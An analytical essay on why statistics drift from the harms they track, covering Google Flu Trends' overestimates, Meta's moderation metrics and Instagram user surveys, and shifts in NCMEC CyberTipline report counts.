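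Another possible explanation is overfitting, where the model picks up coincidences in its training data. This fits the failure of spring 2009 well, since a model that partly detects winter will miss an epidemic in May. Cook and colleagues argue against overfitting because the original model did as well on held-out data as on the seasons used for fitting. But the held-out data also came from winter, so a query that only tracks winter would have passed. Overfitting also doesn't explain very well why a model would overestimate flu for two years in a row.

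Lazer and colleagues think that changes to Google's search engine were at least partly responsible for the overestimates. In June 2011 Google announced that it had begun suggesting related searches, so someone looking up flu might see a suggested search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it announced that searches for symptoms like "fever" and "cough" would return possible diagnoses, which could prompt people to look up how to tell a cold from the flu. These extra searches would raise the flu estimate. The long run of overestimates began in August 2011, shortly after the first announcement.

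Searches for flu treatments and for the difference between a cold and the flu rose and fell with the model's errors. This evidence is circumstantial because Google never published its list of queries, so nobody outside the company could check whether the model used those searches. Google could have tested the idea directly by withholding the suggestions from some users and comparing their searches with those of users who saw them.

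Copeland and colleagues at Google retrained the same kind of model on data from 2003 to 2012 and applied it to the bad winter, which helps a little to separate these explanations. For the week beginning 13 January, the retrained model gave 8.21%, closer than the original model's 10.56% but still far above the measured 4.52%. So about two-fifths of the error at the peak came from using a model that was more than three years old. The rest may have been new that season, which would fit the news explanation. But retraining on nine years of data would also have diluted any change in behaviour that began in 2011, so the result doesn't rule out the search suggestions. It seems likely that both contributed, though how much each did can't be determined from the public evidence.

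### What regular recalibration would have done

If the estimate was too high one week, it was very likely too high the next. This pattern makes it possible to correct the signal without knowing why it is wrong, as long as official figures keep arriving.

A crude correction subtracts an earlier week's error from the current estimate. For the week beginning 30 December 2012, Google estimated 8.62% and the CDC reported 4.65%, a difference of 3.97 percentage points. Subtracting that difference from Google's estimate of 10.56% two weeks later gives 6.59%, which is still too high but reduces the error from about six points to two.

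Lazer and colleagues used a fuller version. Let *G* be Google's estimate and *C* the CDC's figure, with *t* for the current week. Their model was

*C*(*t*) = *α* + *β*₁*G*(*t*) + *β*₂*C*(*t*−2) + *β*₃[*G*(*t*−2) − *C*(*t*−2)] + *β*₄[*G*(*t*−3) − *C*(*t*−3)] + a term for the week of the year

The two terms in square brackets are Google's most recent known errors. On weeks up to 2013 that were not used for fitting, Flu Trends alone had a mean absolute error of 0.486 percentage points. A model that used only old CDC figures and the time of year was more accurate, with an error of 0.311. Combining Flu Trends with that model reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches still held some information that the official figures lacked, even while the published estimates were misleading.

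Later work broadly supports this. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected the estimates with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, using the previous three weeks of data. Outside 2012/13, this reduced the mean squared error by 44%. In 2012/13, the reduction was 80% according to the paper's abstract and 89% according to its results table.

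Kandula and Shaman argue that critics had been too harsh on Flu Trends. The CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports come in, so officials at the time had only a preliminary number, which was also wrong. But the mean squared error of Flu Trends was about 2.5 times that of the preliminary numbers, again leaving out 2012/13. The paper also describes the corrected estimates as more accurate than the CDC's first numbers, but its tables seem to show only that they beat a forecast made from earlier CDC figures. The corrected estimates had an error of 0.215, compared with 0.301 for the forecast and 0.143 for the preliminary numbers. The advantage of the search data was that it was available about a week sooner than the preliminary numbers.

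### The end of the service and its successors

Google revised the model for the 2013/14 season by dampening surges linked to news coverage and changing the statistical method. Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks and that their peak was about 30% above the CDC's. For 2014/15, according to Stefansen, Google launched a model that used official data as the season went on. Kandula and Shaman did not find it markedly better than the earlier versions.

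Google Research's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) announced the end of the public site that August. Google would instead give its search data to research groups and the CDC so they could build their own models. The announcement didn't give accuracy as a reason.

Yang and colleagues' model, ARGO, shows how much the design could improve. Every week it refits itself to the previous two years of data, using past CDC figures and the frequencies of individual queries. It starts with 100 queries and in a typical week keeps about 14, dropping those that no longer help. From 2009 to 2015, its root mean square error was 0.61 times that of the naive method, compared with 2.2 times for Flu Trends. ARGO also went wrong when search behaviour changed suddenly, but it recovered faster. In 2012/13 it missed the peak by one week, while Flu Trends missed it by about four. These tests were retrospective,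 so the model's builders already knew how Flu Trends had failed.

*Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* found that a constantly refitted model that included Flu Trends data had errors 16.0% to 52.7% smaller than one using past flu levels alone.

Google employees have since returned to using searches alone. In *Compressing Search with Language Models*, Mulc and Steele (2024) turned about two million queries related to colds and flu into embeddings and averaged them by week. This lets a model handle misspellings and synonyms without anyone choosing 45 queries. They trained it on data from 2019 to 2022 and tested it on the 2022/23 season, where its estimates were off by 5.5% on average and correlated at 0.99 with the official figures.

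A simpler model in the same paper had a correlation of 0.98 and an average error of 24.9%, so the correlations hardly distinguish a good model from a poor one. One season is also too short to show whether the new model will stay accurate. The original Flu Trends passed a similar test in 2007/08. Mulc and Steele recommend caution and further testing.

### Covariate, label and concept drift

Engineers use the word "drift" for changes that can make a model's estimates wrong after release, and they distinguish three kinds by what changes. Here the inputs, *X*, are the searches, and the outcome, *Y*, is whether somebody is ill.

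Covariate drift is a change in the mix of inputs, *P*(*X*), while the chance of the outcome for a given input, *P*(*Y* | *X*), stays the same. For example, more young adults might start using Google, while a given search by a young adult remains as likely as before to come from someone with flu. The model can still predict poorly if it was fitted to data with few young adults in it.

Label drift occurs when the outcome becomes more or less common, changing *P*(*Y*), while people with and without it behave as before, so *P*(*X* | *Y*) stays the same. A bad flu winter is an example of label drift, and Flu Trends was built to detect this kind of change.

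Concept drift is a change in *P*(*Y* | *X*) that isn't caused by the outcome becoming more or less common. For example, if healthy people start looking up flu symptoms because of the news, or because Google suggested it, a search for flu symptoms becomes weaker evidence of illness.

The flag-rate equation shows why it is hard to tell these apart. Treat a flu search as a flag on a person. Suppose that 2% of people are ill in a given week, that 30% of ill people make a flu search, and that 1% of healthy people do. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to show the problem:

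| Situation | Ill | Ill people who search | Healthy people who search | All people who search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 2% | 30% | 1% | 1.58% |
| Illness doubles (label drift) | 4% | 30% | 1% | 2.16% |
| News alarms healthy people (concept drift) | 2% | 30% | 1.6% | 2.17% |
| Illness doubles, but ill people use other words (label and concept drift) | 4% | 15% | 1% | 1.56% |

A monitor without outcome labels, meaning data on who was ill, has only the last column. It can't distinguish a doubling of illness from a week of alarming headlines, and Google thinks its model made roughly this mistake in 2012/13. In the bottom row, its reading would be ordinary even though illness had doubled, much as in spring 2009.

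Such a monitor can detect covariate drift, because that is a change in the inputs. It can also detect label or concept drift if the inputs change, but it cannot distinguish between the two, and it will miss concept drift that leaves the inputs looking the same.

Examining the inputs in more detail helps somewhat. In the updated model, searches for specific symptoms fell from 39% of query volume before the pandemic to 28% in the first wave and 20% in the second, while terms for influenza itself rose from 3% to 11% and then fell to 8%. Anyone with the search logs could have seen this shift without doctors' reports. But Cook and colleagues found that the updated model's estimates stayed accurate through both waves, so an alarm based on the mix of queries would have been a false alarm. The original model did fail, and the CDC's figures were needed to tell which model was still accurate.

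## Content-moderation dashboards and what users say they experience

The errors of Google Flu Trends came to light because the CDC published its own flu figures every week. No public agency counts bullying on Instagram, so outsiders mostly depend on figures from its owner, Meta. Those figures count violations of Meta's rules, a proxy for harm to users. In 2021 Instagram also asked a random sample of users about bad experiences they had had on the platform in the past week, and a lawsuit later made the results public.

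### Content actioned and proactive rate

"Content actioned" is the number of posts, comments and other items that a company removed, covered with a warning or otherwise acted on for breaking its rules. Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) explains that the number depends on both how much violating content people post and how well the company finds it. A rise can therefore mean more abuse or better detection. Facebook disabled 1.2 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2018 and 2.19 billion in the first quarter of 2019, and attributed the increase to automated attacks that created huge numbers of accounts at once.

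The count also includes mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced in a quarter. For 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals. Calculating the share of removals that were wrong would require dividing by the number of removals instead.

The proactive rate is the share of actioned content that the company found and acted on before any user reported it. If *P* is the number of items the company found first and *R* the number it removed after a report, then

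proactive rate = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

Violating content that nobody finds is in neither part of the fraction. The invented figures below show what this can do:

| Situation | Violating posts | Company finds first | Removed after a report | Never removed | Content actioned | Proactive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 75% |
| Abuse doubles, users report less | 2,000 | 720 | 80 | 1,200 | 800 | 90% |
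| Abuse unchanged, users report more | 1,000 | 600 | 350 | 50 | 950 | 63% |

In the second row, the company's systems find only 36% of the abuse, down from 60%, and six times as many violating posts stay up. Yet the proactive rate improves by 15 percentage points, and the amount of content actioned stays the same. Users might report less because they have learned that reports achieve nothing, or because the abuse has moved into groups whose members enjoy it. In the third row, the platform is cleaner than before, but the proactive rate is worse.

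In *Proactive rate*, its explanation of the metric, Meta acknowledges that the rate leaves out violations it failed to detect and that better user reporting could lower the rate. Meta also describes an attack in which spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. If Meta catches the link before anyone reports it, the rate rises during the attack and falls afterwards, even though detection has not improved. Meta still uses the rate to indicate how effectively it detects violations.

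Hate speech on Facebook is the best-known example. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, reported that the proactive rate, the share of removed hate speech that Facebook found before users reported it, had risen from 23.6% to over 97%. According to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*, documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen showed that Facebook's own researchers estimated the company dealt with only about 3 to 5% of hate speech. Both figures can be right. If people post 1,000 hateful items and Facebook removes 40, 39 of which it found first, its proactive rate is 97.5%, but it has removed only 4% of the hate speech.

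Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". But he thought the critics were wrong to focus on removals. When Facebook isn't confident enough to remove a post, it can show the post to fewer people, which reduces the harm without adding to the number of removals. He wanted people to judge the company by how much hate speech users see.

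### Prevalence by views

Rosen's preferred metric was prevalence, which for Meta means the share of views that go to violating content. If item *j* has *C*ⱼ views, and *Y*ⱼ is 1 when the item breaks a rule and 0 when it doesn't, then

prevalence = Σ *C*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ / Σ *C*ⱼ

A platform can't label every item, so it samples views and has reviewers label what was on the screen. Facebook (2019) explained that a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. YouTube's "violative view rate" is likewise an estimate of the share of views that go to videos that break its rules.

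Prevalence is a much better metric than the proactive rate because it samples views of all posts, including those that no detector or user flagged, so it can count content the company missed. It is close to a reference measurement of how often users see rule-breaking content.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, measures this prevalence daily. A plain random sample would contain very few violations, so the system is more likely to sample posts that have many views or that a classifier scores as risky. It then weights each sampled post to correct for the uneven sampling. A language model labels the posts at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Across Pinterest's policies, prevalence correlates only weakly with the number of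 user reports that Pinterest confirmed, so a team that watched only those reports could easily misjudge what users were seeing.

The labels have to be extremely accurate when violations are this rare, as the flag-rate equation implies. At a prevalence of 0.05%, mislabeling one harmless view in 2,000 as a violation would double the figure. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would also start using AI to help measure prevalence.

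Even with perfect labels, a metric based on views can improve while users see as much abuse as before. Suppose a teenager sees 2,000 items a week on Instagram, one of which is an insult aimed at her. That is a prevalence of 0.05%. If the app then shows her 2,000 more items a week, all harmless, prevalence falls to 0.025%, although she still gets one insult a week. Prevalence also gives every view equal weight, so a threat that only its target reads counts for a millionth as much as a crude joke with a million views. Facebook compared the metric to testing air for pollutants. That comparison suits gory videos, which can upset anyone who comes across them, but works less well for bullying, which mostly hurts one person.

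According to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), an outside advisory group that examined prevalence, content actioned and proactive rate considered them reasonable ways to measure violations. This leaves open whether violations are a good measure of harm.

### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

Instagram ran its survey between 27 June and 8 July 2021. The results are in *Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) Survey*, an internal slide deck that became public in January 2024 as an exhibit in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta.

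The survey covered 22 issues, including bullying, unwanted sexual advances, hate, nudity and self-harm. It asked each respondent about five, chosen at random. Respondents could answer that they had experienced the problem in the past week, that they had experienced it only before then, or that they hadn't experienced it. Anyone who reported a problem from the past week then got follow-up questions about one such problem, including where on Instagram it had happened and whether they had felt supported.

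The respondents came from two groups. The production group used the normal version of Instagram, and the holdout group used a version without the well-being teams' recent changes. If the changes worked, the production group should have reported fewer problems. Instagram chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. The deck reports three significant differences. The production group was less likely to have seen disturbing violence or to have had trouble posting, but more likely to worry about data privacy. For issues that no team was working on, Instagram surveyed only the production group.

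In the past week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five issues they were asked about. The share was 54.1% among 13- to 15-year-olds and 31.2% among people aged 45 and over.

The best-known figures from the survey are higher than the deck supports. Arturo Bejar had led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. On 5 October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that 21.8% of 13- to 15-year-olds had been the target of bullying in the past week and 24.4% had received unwanted advances. In notes to Bejar's *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, he explains that company researchers had given him unadjusted numbers. They were shares of the teenagers who had had some bad experience, when they should have been shares of all teenagers of that age. Multiplying them by 54.1% gives a rough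 correction:

| Past seven days, ages 13–15 | In the email | Multiplied by 54.1% | Other figures for the same age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of bullying | 21.8% | 11.8% | 14.4% of boys, 8.6% of girls |
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 39.4% | 21.3% | 14.6% of boys, 27.4% of girls |
| Unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13.2% | 13% after the researchers' revision |

The figures for boys and girls come from the deck, and the 13% comes from Bejar's statement to a US Senate subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023). These figures agree well with the corrected values, so about one in eight seems a fair summary for both bullying and unwanted advances.

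### Can the survey and the prevalence figure both be right?

Later in 2021, Meta published the prevalence of bullying and harassment for the first time. In *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment*, Davis and Bhattacharyya put it at 0.05 to 0.06% of views on Instagram for the third quarter, which began during the survey. The survey's figure for young teenagers was about 12%, roughly 200 times as high.

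That ratio means very little, because one figure is a share of views and the other is a share of people over a week. Suppose someone sees 2,000 items a week. At a prevalence of 0.05%, one of them will contain bullying on average. If every view has the same independent chance of containing bullying, the probability of seeing at least one such item is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A prevalence that sounds negligible could mean that most users see bullying every week. In the survey, people aged 22 to 26 were the most likely to have witnessed bullying, at 31.1%. This is well below 63%, and about the rate expected for someone who sees 750 items a week.

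But views are unlikely to be independent. If all the bullying reached the same tenth of users, each of them would see about ten such items a week, everybody else would see none, and prevalence would still be 0.05%. Meta's figure is compatible with almost any survey result, so the survey doesn't show that the figure was wrong. The figure also doesn't measure how many people saw bullying, let alone how many were its targets.

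The survey's headline figure of 51.6% is not the share of users who suffered harm, because the 22 issues included too many ads, the app crashing, and too few people seeing one's posts. The figure also depends on how many issues each person was asked about. If the issues were independent, asking everyone about all 22 would have raised it to about 96%. The real number would probably be lower, since people with one problem are more likely to have others, but it would still be well above 51.6%.

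The results for single issues are more useful, although some of the questions were broad. The bullying question included being insulted, disrespected or left out, which would cover many ordinary teenage experiences. The survey asked for respondents' age at the end, and only 67.5% got that far. Those who had reported a problem had to answer follow-up questions first, so they may have dropped out more often. If so, the rates for each age group are too low.

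### What the definition leaves out

The better reason to doubt the prevalence figure is its definition. Davis and Bhattacharyya explain that it includes only bullying that Meta can recognise without further information, such as a report from the person affected. Their example is someone posting "hi slut" on another person's page, which may be a joke between close friends or abuse from a stranger, and often only the target can tell which. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* still describes the bullying metric as limited to cases that don't require a deeper understanding of context.

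Other upsetting behaviour doesn't break the rules. Bejar told Zuckerberg in an email that someone had commented "Get back to the kitchen" on his 16-year-old daughter's post about cars. She was deeply upset, but he thought the comment was far from violating any policy. The prevalence figure would therefore exclude it even if detection and labelling were perfect. A metric that concentrates on public posts is also poorly suited to measuring unwanted sexual advances, since respondents said 68.6% of them happened in direct messages.

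Bejar thinks such cases are the norm. He testified that during his first period at Facebook, well over 90% of the issues people reported did not technically violate policy. In half of the cases teenagers considered most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders. His notes also mention 2018 Facebook research in which users rated violating content and "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking a rule, as equally harmful. This evidence is suggestive, but it is mostly older than the survey and comes from Facebook rather than Instagram.

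Nobody seems to have measured how much of the harm the definition misses. In the email, Bejar wrote that the company didn't know what percentage of the content people experience as harassment violates policy. He asked what would follow if it were only a single-digit percentage, but he had no estimate. Meta could find out by asking survey respondents to point to the post or message that upset them and having reviewers check it against the rules. The team that ran TRIPS, the company's regular survey of user perceptions, planned to link survey answers to specific pieces of content.

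### Whether the metric set the company's priorities

Bejar argues that the choice of metric affected what Meta did about harm. He says that once Meta adopts a metric, employees have concrete incentives to improve it, and the metric helps determine how many people work on a problem. Staff who were paid to reduce prevalence had little reason to work on distress that prevalence didn't count. In November 2020 his team proposed formal goals for reducing bad experiences as users defined them, but he says the company did not adopt all of the team's recommendations.

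He also thought that user reports were no substitute. In his email, he estimated that 1% of people with a bad experience reported it and 2% of those got the content taken down, or one removal for every 5,000 bad experiences. The estimate is rough and based on the same 51%, which includes ads and crashes that few people would report as abuse. But even if reporting were ten times as common for serious problems, a count of reports would miss nine out of ten of them.

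Meta says it uses both kinds of measure. The internal documents that Bejar released partly support this, as they show that Meta measured more than violations. In TRIPS (the "Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey"), Meta asked users of Facebook and Instagram about problems such as bullying, nudity and hate speech. The survey team acknowledged in its internal guide that users may define a problem differently from the company's policies. The team encouraged product teams to use the survey to check whether their changes made a noticeable difference, and the guide had a page for teams that wanted to set goals based on it.

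But a company can measure users' experiences without making them a priority. In the same month as Bejar's email, Rosen called prevalence the most important metric and wrote that it "is how we measure our work internally". Meta's *Sharing results* lists five metrics in the company's public enforcement reports: prevalence, content actioned, proactive rate, appeals and restored content. None of them comes from asking users about their experiences. Bejar's account of the incentives is therefore plausible, although the documents don't show how many staff or how much money Meta devoted to each metric.

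### The New Mexico case

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023, and the case went to trial in February 2026. The jury had to decide whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misrepresenting its platforms or failing to disclose their risks. In March it found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The violation count was the jury's estimate of how many people under 18 in the state had used the platforms because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been.

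A judge then heard the state's separate claim that Meta had created a public nuisance. In August 2026 he ruled for the state and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly for mental health treatment. His ruling, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), briefly discusses Meta's enforcement reports. He found that they did not adequately disclose the risks to young users or correct Meta's misrepresentations about its platforms, partly because they are hard to find. App users have to go through a menu, the help section and the community guidelines to reach them, and are not shown a link when they sign up. The judge also found the risk disclosures on Meta's website inadequate.

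The ruling cites Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, who testified that the reports measure Meta's ability to detect problems, not how common the problems are. This is a fair criticism of the proactive rate, but a less fair one of prevalence, which includes content that Meta's detectors missed, though only if the content breaks Meta's rules and reviewers can recognise it. The judge did not find that the published prevalence figures were false, and he did not order Meta to survey its users or publish the results.

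The judge also refused the state's request for an independent child safety monitor. Using Meta's own comparison of itself to a polluting factory, he wrote that a monitor would normally check whether known pollutants were within set limits, but the state wanted one who would also choose the pollutants and the limits. He did order Meta to keep its data library open to researchers, with university oversight boards rather than Meta deciding who qualifies, so outsiders may be able to do some of the measuring.

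The ruling does set one numerical target, which is that Meta must improve the rate at which it detects new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% by the end of five years. Meta must report the rate within 30 days and at least once a year after that. The order gives no formula for the rate. A true detection rate would require an estimate of how much material Meta fails to find, for example from a random sample of content that no detector has flagged. If Meta could report its share of the material that was found before anyone else found it, the rate would have the same flaw as the proactive rate, and Meta could meet the target while more material went undetected. The order also doesn't specify whether the 5% is relative or in percentage points, so a baseline of 60% would have to rise to either 63% or 65%.

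## Counts that move because definitions, labels or reporting rules change

Google Flu Trends went wrong because the public's searches changed. A count can also go wrong because the way of counting changes. Someone may rewrite the definition, retrain the reviewers or pass a law that makes companies report more, while the series keeps the same name.

Let *H* be the number of harmful events, *d* the share that the definition covers, *l* the share of those that reviewers or software recognise, and *r* the share of those that somebody reports. Let *F* be the number of harmless events that get in by mistake. The count is then

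*N* = *H* · *d* · *l* · *r* + *F*

Readers tend to treat a change in *N* as a change in *H*, but any of the other terms can produce it.

### Meta's narrower rules on hate

In January 2025 Meta changed its hateful conduct rules to allow some attacks it had banned. For example, GLAAD's *Social Media Safety Index* (2026) notes that users may still call LGBTQ people "mentally ill". Meta also limited its proactive searches to the most serious violations.

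According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025), prevalence (the share of views that go to violating content) was about the same as before in most areas in Meta's first figures after its policy changes. A spokesperson later said the prevalence of hate speech had stayed stable throughout 2025.

Since January 2025, though, that figure has covered only what the new rules ban. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 views were of content that broke the old rules, and the new rules permit half of that content. Prevalence drops from 0.02% to 0.01% even though the posts on the site are the same. If hateful posts then double, prevalence returns to 0.02%, and the company can truthfully report that it is the same as before the rules changed.

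These numbers are invented, and the real effect could be small. Meta hasn't said how much of the old category it now permits. It could measure that share by having reviewers label one sample of views under both sets of rules.

The number of removals is even harder to interpret. Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest figure since 2018. A narrower definition of hate, less searching for it, and less of it on the platform would each lower the count.

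### Abuse of lawmakers, and a survey of worried users

In June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that wants Meta to restore its old protections, published *Safety Off*, an outside count of abusive Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, 50 from each party. ASIS (2026), an association of security professionals, reports the main result that these comments rose from 24,000 in the six months before Meta changed its protections to 78,000 in the six months after.

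The total number of comments in the sample also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). Dividing by those totals makes the increase look much smaller:

| Type of comment | Before | After | Growth in number | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 3.3 times | 1.09% | 1.39% |
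| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | 0.71% | 0.71% |

As a share of comments, threats and hate rose by roughly two-thirds, but bullying didn't rise. The number of threats matters more than the share to a politician reading the replies. But the share is a better guide to whether weaker moderation made the comments nastier, because Meta had also begun to recommend more political content, which probably brought in many of the extra comments.

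CCDH used two OpenAI language models to sort the comments, and they were about 79% accurate in manual checks. If this means that about four in five flagged comments were abusive, and that share was the same in both periods, the growth figures still hold. The 79% can't be the models' specificity, which is the share of non-abusive comments they correctly left unflagged, because they would then have flagged about a fifth of all comments instead of one in a hundred.

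The lack of a comparison is a bigger problem. Donald Trump returned to office in the same month as the rule change, and a count from another platform would have helped to separate their effects. Older comments also had more time to disappear, unless CCDH collected them as they were posted. On the other hand, the earlier period included the 2024 election, when political abuse should have been high. So the count is fairly good evidence that these politicians received more abuse, but weaker evidence that the new rules caused it. It doesn't contradict Meta's prevalence figure, because comments to 100 politicians make up a tiny part of what people see on Facebook.

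Sherman, Toledo and Garfield (2025) surveyed 7,032 users of Meta's platforms for *More Hate, Fewer Protections*. Of these, 72% thought harmful content aimed at protected groups had increased since January 2025, and 23% saw no change. About a quarter said they had been targets themselves.

Three campaign groups recruited the respondents through their own mailing lists and social media, and Sherman and colleagues warn that the results don't generalise to all users. People on those lists had probably heard about the new rules and disliked them, and one question opened by mentioning Meta's "recent rollbacks". The survey had no earlier round, so the reported increase depends on respondents' memories. The report also seems inconsistent in places. Its summary says one in six respondents had suffered gender-based or sexual violence on the platforms, while its chart appears to put the figure at 23%.

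The survey is decent evidence that many people in these groups felt less safe, but it can't show how much hate increased. Repeating Instagram's 2021 survey of randomly chosen users before and after January 2025 would have been far more informative.

### Retrained reviewers and AI labels

Prevalence also depends on how reviewers label the sampled views. Meta reported higher prevalence in several categories in the third quarter of 2025, including nudity and violent content on both Facebook and Instagram. Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying the increases were "largely due to" better reviewer training and changes to the review process, which affect how samples are labelled.

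Meta gave the same reason the next quarter, when the prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. If that explanation is right, the older figures were too low because reviewers had been missing about a third of the nudity they would now mark.

The figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook show how hard such a series is to read:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the latest change |
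|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to make fewer wrongful removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and review process |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure roughly tripled in a year and a half. Some of the increase is probably real and some comes from labelling, but Meta hasn't published how much comes from each. It does disclose that the labelling changed. Otherwise, outsiders would have assumed the whole increase was real.

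Meta's next reports were due to reflect its use of AI in measuring prevalence. In them, nudity accounted for 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10–0.11% two quarters earlier. Meta credits the fall to large language models, which it had deployed "to close enforcement gaps".

Using similar models for enforcement and measurement is risky. If the enforcement model fails to recognise a kind of nudity, that content stays on the site, and the measuring model then labels it as harmless in the sample. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 views contain nudity, and both models recognise 60 of them but miss the other 40, which are in an unfamiliar style. If enforcement cuts the recognisable kind to 30 while the unfamiliar kind doubles to 80, total nudity rises from 100 to 110, but the measured figure falls from 60 to 30.

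A labeller who missed 40% of all nudity at random would report a rise from 60 to 66 when the true count rose from 100 to 110. The reported count would be too low but would still move in the right direction. A labeller whose errors are shared is therefore worse than one whose errors are independent, even if both are equally accurate at the start.

There is no public evidence that this has happened at Meta. The fall in nudity may well be real, since the models were meant to remove more of it. Meta's overview of the figures doesn't say whether AI labelled the nudity samples, or whether the models used for labelling and removal are related. Human labels on part of the same sample would help rule out the problem.

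### Why reports of child abuse fell by 15.7 million

US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) when they become aware of it, but doesn't require them to look for it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024.

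In *Testimony of Yiota Souras*, Souras (2025), NCMEC's chief legal officer, explained the drop to a House of Representatives committee. Since March 2024, Meta had been "bundling" related reports. If thousands of users share the same viral image, Meta can now send a small set of reports that lists every user and incident. Counted by incident, the 2024 total was 29.2 million. Bundling therefore explains 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop in reports, or about 55%, and lost no information about abuse.

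The other 7 million reflected a real fall in what companies reported. Meta had stopped sending some images that broke its own rules but weren't legally CSAM, and that accounts for at most 200,000 of the drop. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss each reported at least 20% less than the year before, and Souras couldn't say why.

Souras considered encryption the most likely cause. Meta introduced default end-to-end encryption in Facebook Messenger between December 2023 and the summer of 2024. Only the sender and recipient can read a message encrypted this way, so Meta can't scan it. After adjusting for bundling and the change in what Meta sends, NCMEC found that Facebook had reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents. That is nearly the whole fall, so increases elsewhere must have roughly cancelled out the declines at the other companies.

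The timing and size of the drop fit this explanation, though NCMEC has no direct test of it. Souras also told the committee that the drop "does not mean fewer crimes are occurring". This is very plausible, because encryption reduces what Meta can see and gives offenders no reason to stop. But the reports can't establish it. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its figures reflect only the level of reporting, not how common any crime is.

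The REPORT Act of May 2024 raised other CyberTipline figures by requiring companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives 8,480 trafficking reports from online platforms in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to the law and considers the new figure more realistic.

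The cause of the rise in enticement reports is less clear. They had already grown from 44,000 in 2021 to 186,000 in 2023, before the law existed, and then reached 546,000 in 2024 and 1.4 million in 2025. The new duty must explain part of the later growth, but something else was already increasing the numbers.

### The surge in "AI-related" reports

The CyberTipline form has a checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Companies ticked it when they reported AI-generated images, users' typed requests for such images, or old abuse images they had found in training data. NCMEC received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* put the figure for 2025 at 1.5 million, of which 1.1 million came from a single Amazon account.

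Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traced how the misunderstanding spread. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them after scanning its training data for matches with known abuse images, and none concerned an AI-generated image. Bloomberg did not publish this until January 2026, and by then a press release for a Senate bill had cited the *Times* story.

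Most of the matches weren't abuse images either. Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley in a letter that it had reviewed all 1,098,047 reports from 2025 and confirmed 4,376. It retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.6%. Nearly all of Amazon's contribution was *F* in the formula at the start.

The scanner's specificity was extremely high. Amazon scanned billions of items, so even if the total was only two billion, fewer than one harmless item in 1,000 set off a false alarm. But false alarms still far outnumbered real cases, as in the chatbot example. Amazon had also deliberately chosen an over-inclusive threshold. That is reasonable for cleaning training data, where a false match only means discarding one picture, but it makes the resulting count a poor basis for a crime statistic.

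NCMEC later changed the 2025 figure on its website to "more than 400,000", which is still about six times the 2024 figure. The revised figure includes over 145,000 reports of people using AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, over 30,000 attempts to generate material by uploading a file with a text prompt, and over 7,000 reports of people generating or possessing AI-made material. NCMEC couldn't tell how AI was involved in about half of the 400,000.

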